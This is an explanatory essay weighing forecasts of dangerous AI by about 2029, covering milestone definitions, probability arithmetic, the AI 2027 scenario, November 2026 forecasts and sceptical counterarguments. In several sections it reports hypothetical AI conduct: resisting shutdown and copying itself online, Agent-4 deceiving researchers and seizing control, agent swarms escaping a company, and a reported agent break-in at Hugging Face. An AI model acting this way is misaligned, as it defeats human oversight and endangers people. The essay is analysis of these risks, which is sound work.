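# Forecasts of dangerous AI by about 2029: the arguments and the track record

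## What was predicted for about 2029

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach an important threshold, such as doing the work of AI researchers or endangering civilisation. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), an account by the forecasting group AI Futures Project of its methods. Most people who considered the question expected it to take longer. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, even "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years, as the philosopher Toby Ord recalls in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. Today the phrase means that AI able to transform or endanger the world will probably arrive within a few years.

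In April 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with the dangers of AI, published a much shorter forecast, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation and funds a good deal of AI safety research.

The author was reacting to a single week of announcements. Google had presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and robotics researchers had posted work in which language models planned a robot's actions. The economics blog Marginal Revolution copied the author's list of links into its post *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, and the copy also includes DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for making pictures from written descriptions. The author estimated from these results a better than 30% chance that, within three to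 seven years, cheaper computing and the priorities of AI organisations would "put these systems at extremely dangerous levels of capability".

The author based the number on a guess about engineering, explaining in the comments that the new papers together held a large part of what one would need to build something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for the real world instead of a board. The author thought that combining the parts would almost certainly not work immediately, but gave it a better than 30% chance of working with about five years of parallel research.

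The danger was an AI that nobody could switch off. The author argued that nobody knew how to build a system that pursues goals and also lets people turn it off, and that staying switched on helps with most goals. A capable system with internet access would therefore copy itself to as many places as it could, and people would probably lose the ability to limit what it did next. Engineers normally get complicated machines right by trial and error, which requires being able to stop the machine and try again.

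On 10 April, within days of posting, the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew the call to pull the fire alarm, because an alarm was unlikely to lead to a well-planned common effort. The author still stood by the stated probability of "roughly-human" AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do almost everything a person can), but added a doubt about whether such an AI could quickly "FOOM", forum slang for improving itself at explosive speed. That doubt calls into question the step from human-level AI to extreme danger.

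The forecast window opened in April 2025 and closes in April 2029, seven years after April 2022. The author named no most likely year within the window and did not single out 2029. The author also did not say that dangerous AI was more likely than not by then, because "more than 30%" is only a minimum and is consistent with, for example, a 35% chance. As of December 2026, the window has been open for twenty months and has twenty-eight left.

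The harder problem is that "dangerous" is vague, so a reader in 2029 could agree with the author about what had happened and still disagree about whether the forecast had come true. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022) responded to the post by offering to bet against it on seven concrete milestones. In the discussion, Barnett and Besiroglu reasonably complained that they could find no specific claims in the post to bet on.

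### Which event the date refers to

This problem extends beyond one forum post. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts six things people may mean when they talk about the time left, from the development of a system with some particular ability to the death of every human being. It helps to treat these as successive stages, each with its own date.

The lowest level is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A model can pass one without changing much outside the test. OpenAI's GDPval is about as realistic as benchmarks get, because hundreds of experts helped write its tasks, which come from real jobs across the US economy. GPT-5.2 matched the human professionals soon after the benchmark came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the research institute Epoch AI pointed out in *How close is AI to taking my job*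 that the economic effects of AI remained muted. Barnett had made the general version of this argument in 2022, when he said that AI had done well on one benchmark after another since 2012 and that researchers wrote a harder one each time.

The next rungs concern the automation of AI research itself. They get so much attention because of a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that progress keeps accelerating. The AI Futures Project defines its two research milestones by what a company would sooner give up, and its third by comparison with human experts:

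- An Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI for which a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The difference from the Automated Coder is mostly what the group calls research taste: choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them.
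- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, the group asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

These three milestones may or may not come within months of one another. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate the Automated Coder from superintelligence, a level above the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap, so inferring "superintelligence by 2029" from "AI will automate coding by 2029" requires a large additional assumption.

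"AI automates AI research" can fairly describe any of three milestones, which could be several years apart. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, distinguishes them in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Adequacy is the first point at which AI systems could make any progress with no humans at all, even with great difficulty. Parity comes when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. In 2026, Cotra roughly guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

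Destructive capability, the ability of an AI system to cause a catastrophe, is a different kind of rung, and it has two senses. People might misuse the system, for instance to make a weapon they could not have made alone, or the system might do the harm by acting on its own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "AI takeover" and "highly destructive technologies" as separate challenges, which is sensible because they have different requirements. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a model that is expert in one dangerous field, but the model does not need to be able to plan for months or resist being switched off. Takeover requires both of those abilities, plus goals that conflict with human ones. The 2022 post was about the second sense.

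Forecasts that humans will lose control go further than forecasts of capability. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, from a visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge. The point of no return could pass without anyone noticing. In November 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, gave about a 50% chance that it would come by 2030. Forecasts of catastrophe go furthest. An AI able to cause a catastrophe may never do so, because its developers may have made it safe or because nobody with access to it wants to.

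These stages may not come in order. An AI could help someone build a biological weapon without being able to do an AI researcher's job. The 2022 post similarly argues that self-driving cars and dish-handling robots need excellent models of the visual world, whereas an AI could run out of control through extremely capable software engineering alone. On that view, slow progress in robotics is weak evidence of when AI will become dangerous. Someone who thinks that power over the world requires power over physical things will find the same slow progress reassuring.

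### How a definition can move a date by a decade

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour, not even to mine the quartz for their chips. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They disagree about the technology, mainly robots.

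But two people who accept everything Lee believes about robots could still give dates at least ten years apart if they are forecasting different things. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society, making all the high-level decisions and directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, "a decade or longer" before it could do without the workers. Which date matters depends on the outcome people fear. Cotra thinks AI systems would need full self-sufficiency to wipe out humanity, but people could lose control of their society well before that.

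Surveys show the same effect on a larger scale. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the 69-year gap is probably due mostly to the wording of the questions rather than to a difference in the technology required.

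The term AGI is now vague enough that people disagree about whether it already exists. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Cotra, in another issue of Planned Obsolescence, replied that it did not and asked for clearer milestones. Precise definitions matter most when the predicted date is close. Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

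### Median, mode and a 30% chance

Suppose two forecasters do agree on the event. They can still talk past each other, because a forecast of this kind is a spread of probabilities over many years and a single date can summarise it in more than one way. Here is an invented example for some milestone:

| Time of arrival | Chance of arrival then | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
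| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, falls in 2030. This forecaster can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year and also give a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2028. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen earlier than now, but it could happen decades later if some obstacle turns out to be hard. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder was an extreme case, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

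The invented table is close to a real forecast. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. In the Forethought essay, Ord thinks "4 years" is a poor summary of this distribution, since nearly everyone would take it to mean "between 3 and 5 years". Ord suggests that a sensible policy maker who understood the distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such an AI would arrive. Ord admits that this slightly undersells the forecast, but it is more accurate than any single year.

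Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the scenario in *AI 2027* in what was then their modal (most likely) year, though their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that the forecast had slipped, but they measured the slip from the old mode to a new median. Comparing medians, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Forecasts also come with conditions. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow down, those forecasts no longer apply, and the absence of such systems in 2027 would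 not count against them.

If the event given a 30% chance in 2022 has not happened by about 2029, that alone will be only weak evidence against the forecast. Even when such forecasts are well judged, about seventy in a hundred of the events will not happen. Suppose one forecaster says 30% and another says 5%, and we trust both equally at first. If the event doesn't happen, the sceptic gave that outcome 95% and the other forecaster gave it 70%. That ratio of about 1.4 to 1 raises our trust in the sceptic from 50% to about 58%. If the event does happen, the ratio is 30 to 5, or six to one, in favour of the first forecaster, and our trust in that forecaster rises to about 86%.

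Someone who gives an event a 30% chance need not bet on it at even odds. One commenter made this objection to Barnett and Besiroglu, who replied that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post should have given them much more than a 30% chance.

Such forecasts can still be tested against evidence. A forecaster who makes many of them builds up a record, and the steps towards the main event can come early or late. But both tests need an event that people can recognise when it happens. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated a little under a 30% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028, about double their earlier estimate. The LessWrong post gives nearly the same probability for nearly the same date, but the Redwood forecast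 is easier to check because outsiders who can see how an AI company does its research will be able to tell, at least roughly, whether it came true.

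## The case for dangerous AI by about 2029

People who expect dangerous AI soon seldom write their argument out step by step. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives about a 50% chance that general intelligence able to improve itself fast and without limit will exist by 2029. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a sceptic who talked this over with Demski came away unsatisfied. The sceptic had often asked people with such views to spell out their reasoning, and had mostly failed to get an answer. But the steps are there in the writings of several advocates, and together they go roughly like this:

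1. The inputs to AI keep growing fast. Companies go on adding computing power, money and better algorithms at something like the recent pace for the next few years.
2. Capability follows inputs. The extra computing and the better algorithms keep producing more capable systems, and researchers hit no obstacle that takes many years to get past.
3. The skills that improve first are those of AI research, such as programming and running experiments.
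4. Automated research speeds up further progress, so that several years' worth of it fits into one.
5. The resulting systems, better than human experts at nearly everything, could cause a catastrophe.
6. Nothing slows this down in time.

Hardly anyone relies equally on all six premises. The April 2022 LessWrong post, for instance, relies on the premises about inputs, capability and catastrophe, but expresses doubt that AI would speed up its own progress so dramatically. Since then, advocates have come to rely mostly on the two premises about AI research.

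### From computing power to a feedback loop

A much fuller case appeared in autumn 2022, in an entry for an essay prize from the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The entrant's median date for AGI was around 2030. The entrant used "AGI" to mean AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misused it or if it had the wrong goals, so this was a forecast of dangerous AI.

The entrant argued that intelligence is probably easier to build than people had thought, because a very limited design could already do so much. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it cannot divide large numbers in a single step. Yet it could write working code and keep a story roughly consistent. The entrant expected obvious improvements, such as letting the model work through a problem in stages, to make it considerably more capable.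 The field also looked young, because researchers were still making large gains from simple tricks that nobody could explain.

The entrant was also more than 90% confident that existing hardware would be enough for AGI if someone found the right software. Data-centre revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, grew about 25-fold, from $151 million in one quarter of 2016 to $3.8 billion in one quarter of 2022. The entrant estimated that training GPT-3 would take about a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips a month. At about $12,500 each, those chips would cost $12.5 million. Nvidia's customers were spending over $40 million a day in the 2022 quarter, enough to buy about three such sets of chips daily.

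This argument does not depend on AI speeding up AI research, as the entrant said outright. It is a good argument against confidence in a distant date, since it is fair to ask people who have that confidence where the hard problems are and why they have not already stopped these systems. It is much weaker as an argument for 2030 in particular, because learning that the work is easier than we thought does not show how much of it is left. The entrant admitted that the probabilities were based on intuitions at the time.

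Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to replace the intuition with arithmetic in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he advises anyone who keeps being surprised by AI to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. This is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In his abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. Effective compute therefore grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years.

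Aschenbrenner compared this with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which by this reckoning took AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of the same size would follow by about 2027. The estimate also includes gains from "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's term for turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and work on its own. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

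The sums are easy to check, but they only measure inputs. The argument still assumes that an equal jump in effective compute brings an equal jump in ability, which is the second premise again. School ages are also a loose measure of ability. GPT-4 was far better than any high-school student at recalling facts and far worse at carrying out a week's work.

Aschenbrenner's more important addition was the argument that AI would speed up its own development after AGI. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude in a decade. He argued that vast numbers of AI systems doing research in parallel could make that much progress in a year or less, at least ten times as fast. On this view, superintelligence could follow AGI by about a year. The exact date of AGI would also matter less, because a delay of a year or two in reaching human level is small compared with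 the time that faster research would save afterwards.

Aschenbrenner also argued that nothing would slow the process down, because the American and Chinese governments would race to build superintelligence. According to *summary of situational awareness the decade ahead*, he expected both to realise within a few years how near it was and to pour resources into getting there first. He expected the US government to take over the research itself, partly to keep the secrets from leaking. Rivalry between states would then speed up the work more than rivalry between companies does now.

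The first two premises have held up so far. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on huge amounts of text, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success), giving models more computing time to think about each answer, and better software for running them as agents. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that all four have kept working, and that his estimates of what they would achieve by the end of 2026 were too low.

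### Why research skills might come first

The case for short timelines depends on AI becoming good at AI research before it is good at most other jobs. The main reason to expect this is that computers can check much of the work. If AI improved evenly at everything, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would start only when AI was about as good as people at most jobs.

Developers can train a model very effectively on tasks with cheap automatic checks, because the model can try millions of times and learn from each result. The Redwood Research forecaster whose estimate for 2028 appeared above has measured this effect in software by comparing time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. Redwood Research now puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon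 on METR's standard set of tasks. The forecaster had expected a ratio of only about four, and thinks one well above 100 is plausible.

In the same comparison, though, the horizon on tasks picked at random from the everyday work of AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. So the longest easily checked jobs AI can handle are perhaps 40 to 60 times as long as the longest it can handle in the ordinary work of the people it is supposed to replace. The case for dangerous AI by about 2029 depends a good deal on which kind of work makes up most of AI research.

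Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, thinks it is mostly the first kind. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) starts with mathematics, where computers can check proofs. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous problems in mathematics. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved the problem anyway.

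Patel also argues that mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often just a means to it, while AI companies want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why. The last fifteen years of AI progress required little new theory. Working through a long list of well-defined problems would therefore be very valuable in AI research. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, but an AI researcher whom Patel quotes thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since other researchers had already found important pieces. AI is already good at patiently connecting known pieces.

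This seems right about what AI companies want, but it is less clear that they can check results as easily as in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas testing a new training recipe may take weeks on scarce chips, and a recipe that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

### The plot of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues turned these premises into a dated scenario, *AI 2027*. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and wrote another the same way. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than a hundred readers.

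The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents get many tasks wrong. More specialised agents begin to change how programmers work. Late that year, OpenBrain is building the world's biggest data centres, which allow it to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed.

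OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because that is how it can stay ahead. From there, things go quickly:

- In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.
- In March, OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it.
- By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It has also acquired goals of its own, which OpenBrain did not intend.
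- In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo about those goals to the press. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The two endings branch off from that decision. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears that China will catch up. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals rather than people's, and the government comes to rely on Agent-5 during 2028. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on what looks to people like a peace settlement. In mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

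In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers find that it has been deceiving them, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. These become superintelligent in 2028 and do what the committee wants, and people begin to colonise space around 2030. This is the hopeful ending, but *Introducing AI 2027* describes a world in which a few dozen technology magnates and officials hold most of the power, under what could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

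Even in the worse ending, nearly everyone is alive and many people are richer in April 2029, when the 2022 forecast's window closes. But humans have already lost control, probably more than a year earlier. Someone who judged the forecast only by visible harm would consider it wrong until 2030.

Each extra detail makes a story like this less likely to come true exactly as written, and the scenario's writers call their task impossible. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the co-author saw about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. The most important step is AI's move from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) single out in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Without such a fast transition, the committee would have had years instead of weeks to look into Agent-4.

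### The forecasts of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, several well-known people published much earlier dates than they had given before. They did so mainly because METR, after spending three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

The AI Futures Project published its forecast first, on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo had still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%, and he expected it sooner than anyone else in the group. Patel followed three days later. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The new forecast does not depend on a high opinion of current models. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) calls it totally wrong to think that a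 system like GPT-6 can already do all office work.

Paul Christiano's forecast went furthest, because it was about AI takeover. He put the risk at about 10% next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave his numbers in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin reports that he had already told an audience in Toronto that takeover was a high risk within three years. Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its date (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

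| Forecaster | Event and date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 | "likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35–65% | The same |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | about 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated |
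| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| Christiano | AI takeover within three years | near 50% | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research, in a couple of years or possibly months | expected, no figure | None stated |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | expected, no figure | None stated |
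| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in about 2028 (previously 2031) | central date | None stated |

Other short-timeline forecasters are more cautious about 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are overreacting. In a debate that Patel hosted later in the month (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

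These similar forecasts confirm each other much less than they seem to, because they rely partly on the same METR estimate. Lifland and colleagues name it as the biggest single reason for changing their forecast, Patel presents it as the first piece of evidence, and Constantin reports that Christiano cited it too, along with the recent results in mathematics. If METR's estimate turns out to be much too high, all of these forecasts will probably shift to later dates.

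Christiano's figures also show how much of the danger comes from the later premises. At full speed, he gives about a one-in-three chance that AI becomes superintelligent within a year, and a significantly more than 10% chance that it takes over in that time. If AI can only take over within the year by becoming superintelligent first, the chance of takeover given superintelligence must be significantly more than 30%. Someone could accept his view of AI progress but reject this estimate, which is a claim about control and security.

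Christiano describes a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, calls this a much larger version of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

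He also thinks slowing down at the last moment would be hard. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, someone could steal the system or the methods behind it and continue the work. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He estimated that fixing this would take at least a few months, and possibly six to twelve. So he wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, and admits that few people agree.

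The condition that there is no slowdown therefore matters. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause, so both they and Christiano are trying to bring about the slowdown that the condition rules out. A forecast that assumes no slowdown is also higher than the overall chance of the event. Suppose "likely" means 60% without a slowdown, there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would certainly prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The overall chance of getting one that year is then 60% of 70%, or 42%.

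### Multiplying the premises

The simplest way to combine the six premises is to give each a probability and multiply. The numbers in the "overall" column below are illustrative, and nobody named here has endorsed them. They represent the view of someone who finds every premise more likely than not.

| Premise, for the period to 2029 | Overall | If AI progress is easy | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
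| Inputs keep growing fast | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Capability follows inputs | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Research skills come early | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Automated research speeds up progress | 60% | 85% | 35% |
| The resulting systems could cause a catastrophe | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Nothing slows this in time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All six | 17% | 43% | 5% |

If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all of them are true is 17%. But they almost certainly aren't independent. If researchers keep getting more capable systems by using more computing power, that is some evidence that intelligence is easy to build, which makes it more likely that AI can do research too.

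The two right-hand columns show this effect by assuming two equally likely kinds of world, one where AI progress is easy and one where it is hard. Each premise has the same overall probability as before; for example, 90% is the average of 95% and 85%. But the chance that all six hold rises by nearly half, to 24%, which is the average of 43% and 5%. Once the first three premises have come true, we are probably in an easy world, so the chance of the fourth rises from 60% to about 72%.

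Dependence between the premises can also lower the total. Fast progress frightens people, which makes them more likely to demand a pause. If the chance that nothing slows AI is 55% in the easy world and 85% in the hard one, the total falls back to 20%. The overall column on its own is compatible with any answer from 0 to 60%, depending on how the premises are related. The correct method is to estimate how likely each premise is *given that the earlier ones are true*, and to multiply those estimates. But people find this hard, and tend to give the lower figure they would have given before assuming the earlier premises. The 2022 prize entrant warned that such multiplication easily biases the answer towards uselessly low numbers.

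Another reason to treat the product as too low is that it leaves out routes to dangerous AI that need no feedback loop in research, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In the independent case, inputs and capability could keep growing while one of the two research premises fails. If there is still a 15% chance of a sufficiently dangerous system in that situation, and the same 70% chance that nothing slows it, this route adds about four percentage points to the 17%.

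These totals are for the existence of AI that could cause a catastrophe, which is roughly what the LessWrong post put at above 30%. Six independent premises need to average about 82% each to reach that figure. Two people could both consider every premise likely and still get very different totals, since 90% for each premise gives 53% and 70% for each gives 12%.

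## The case for a later date

People expect dangerous AI well after 2029 for different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not weaken the others. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to keep improving but doubts that automated research will speed it up as much as Kokotajlo thinks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are writing a book on the subject, think the world will take decades to absorb even very capable systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that today's language models can lead to general intelligence.

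### Erdil on the software explosion

In the November 2026 debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years. Patel summarises this as about a 20% chance, before 2029, of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same explosion at over 50%, and Erdil attributes most of the difference to one idea, the "software-only singularity". Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

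In this scenario, a company has a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. An explosion requires the feedback loop in AI research to continue on these alone through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stalls. The company might then make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence that this would happen.

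A lot depends on how quickly the returns shrink. Suppose the first round of automated research makes AI ten times as efficient, and each later round adds 60% as many factors of ten as the round before. The total gain then levels off at 2.5 factors of ten, or about 300-fold. If each round instead adds 90% as many, the total levels off at ten factors of ten, or ten-billion-fold.

Real data matters because people learn many skills from experience. A model can practise programming millions of times inside a data centre, but it can't practise running a hospital ward there because the results come slowly and from outside. Automated researchers could not supply the missing experience by thinking harder, though they might find a way to learn from less of it.

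Patel made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He found it confusing that people could be enthusiastic about this training and also expect human-like AI soon, since a system that learned as people do would not need it. Patel still thinks models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, mainly because he has come to think models can largely automate AI research without those abilities.

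Kokotajlo's reply to Erdil is similar. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data "will melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the need for so much data is permanent. People learn from far less data than models do, so a better method probably exists. But finding it could take a new idea, and as Ord pointed out about mathematics, there is little evidence that AI can open up new fields.

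Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. He debated Matthew Barnett, co-author of the 2022 bet offer, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* when both worked at Epoch. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, and Barnett thought 10 to 15. Erdil's median for full automation is now about 14 years away. The two forecasts concern slightly different events, so the exact size of the shift is unclear.

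Although Erdil's present view points to 2040, he and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different when the event is this important, and that either figure calls for a serious plan. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and to control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both tasks require practical experience, so failure at them would be some evidence that AI acquires such skills slowly.

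### Adoption takes time

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution and said that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics.

Their argument is about the steps between a capable model and a changed world. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, set out four of them:

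- Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as language models.
- Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- Early adoption is when individuals start using the products, for example to make simple apps.
- Adaptation is when people change how they do things to suit the technology. Narayanan's example is software that people personalise to an extreme degree.

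Faster invention does not automatically speed up the other three. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators. This would explain why AI can match professionals on a realistic benchmark such as GDPval while its economic effects remain small.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the superintelligence perspective into three claims: that AI will soon improve itself, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. Someone can accept the direction and reject the speed, as Narayanan and Kapoor more or less do.

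*Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that *AI 2027* addresses the usual obstacles. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments realise how much superintelligence matters and set up special economic zones without many of them. The hope of profit and the arms race between the two countries overcome those that remain. This is plausible for factories and weapons, where a government can remove obstacles by decree, but less so for the many small changes in how people work. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but would not make the essay wrong.

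A better objection, I think many readers will find, is that slow adoption protects people from some dangers much more than others.

Economy-wide job losses would require millions of firms to adopt AI, but a single bad actor could misuse it, and an AI company would not need anyone's permission to automate its own research. Narayanan himself said in the keynote that software engineering and AI research were the first fields to face the question of how to adapt.

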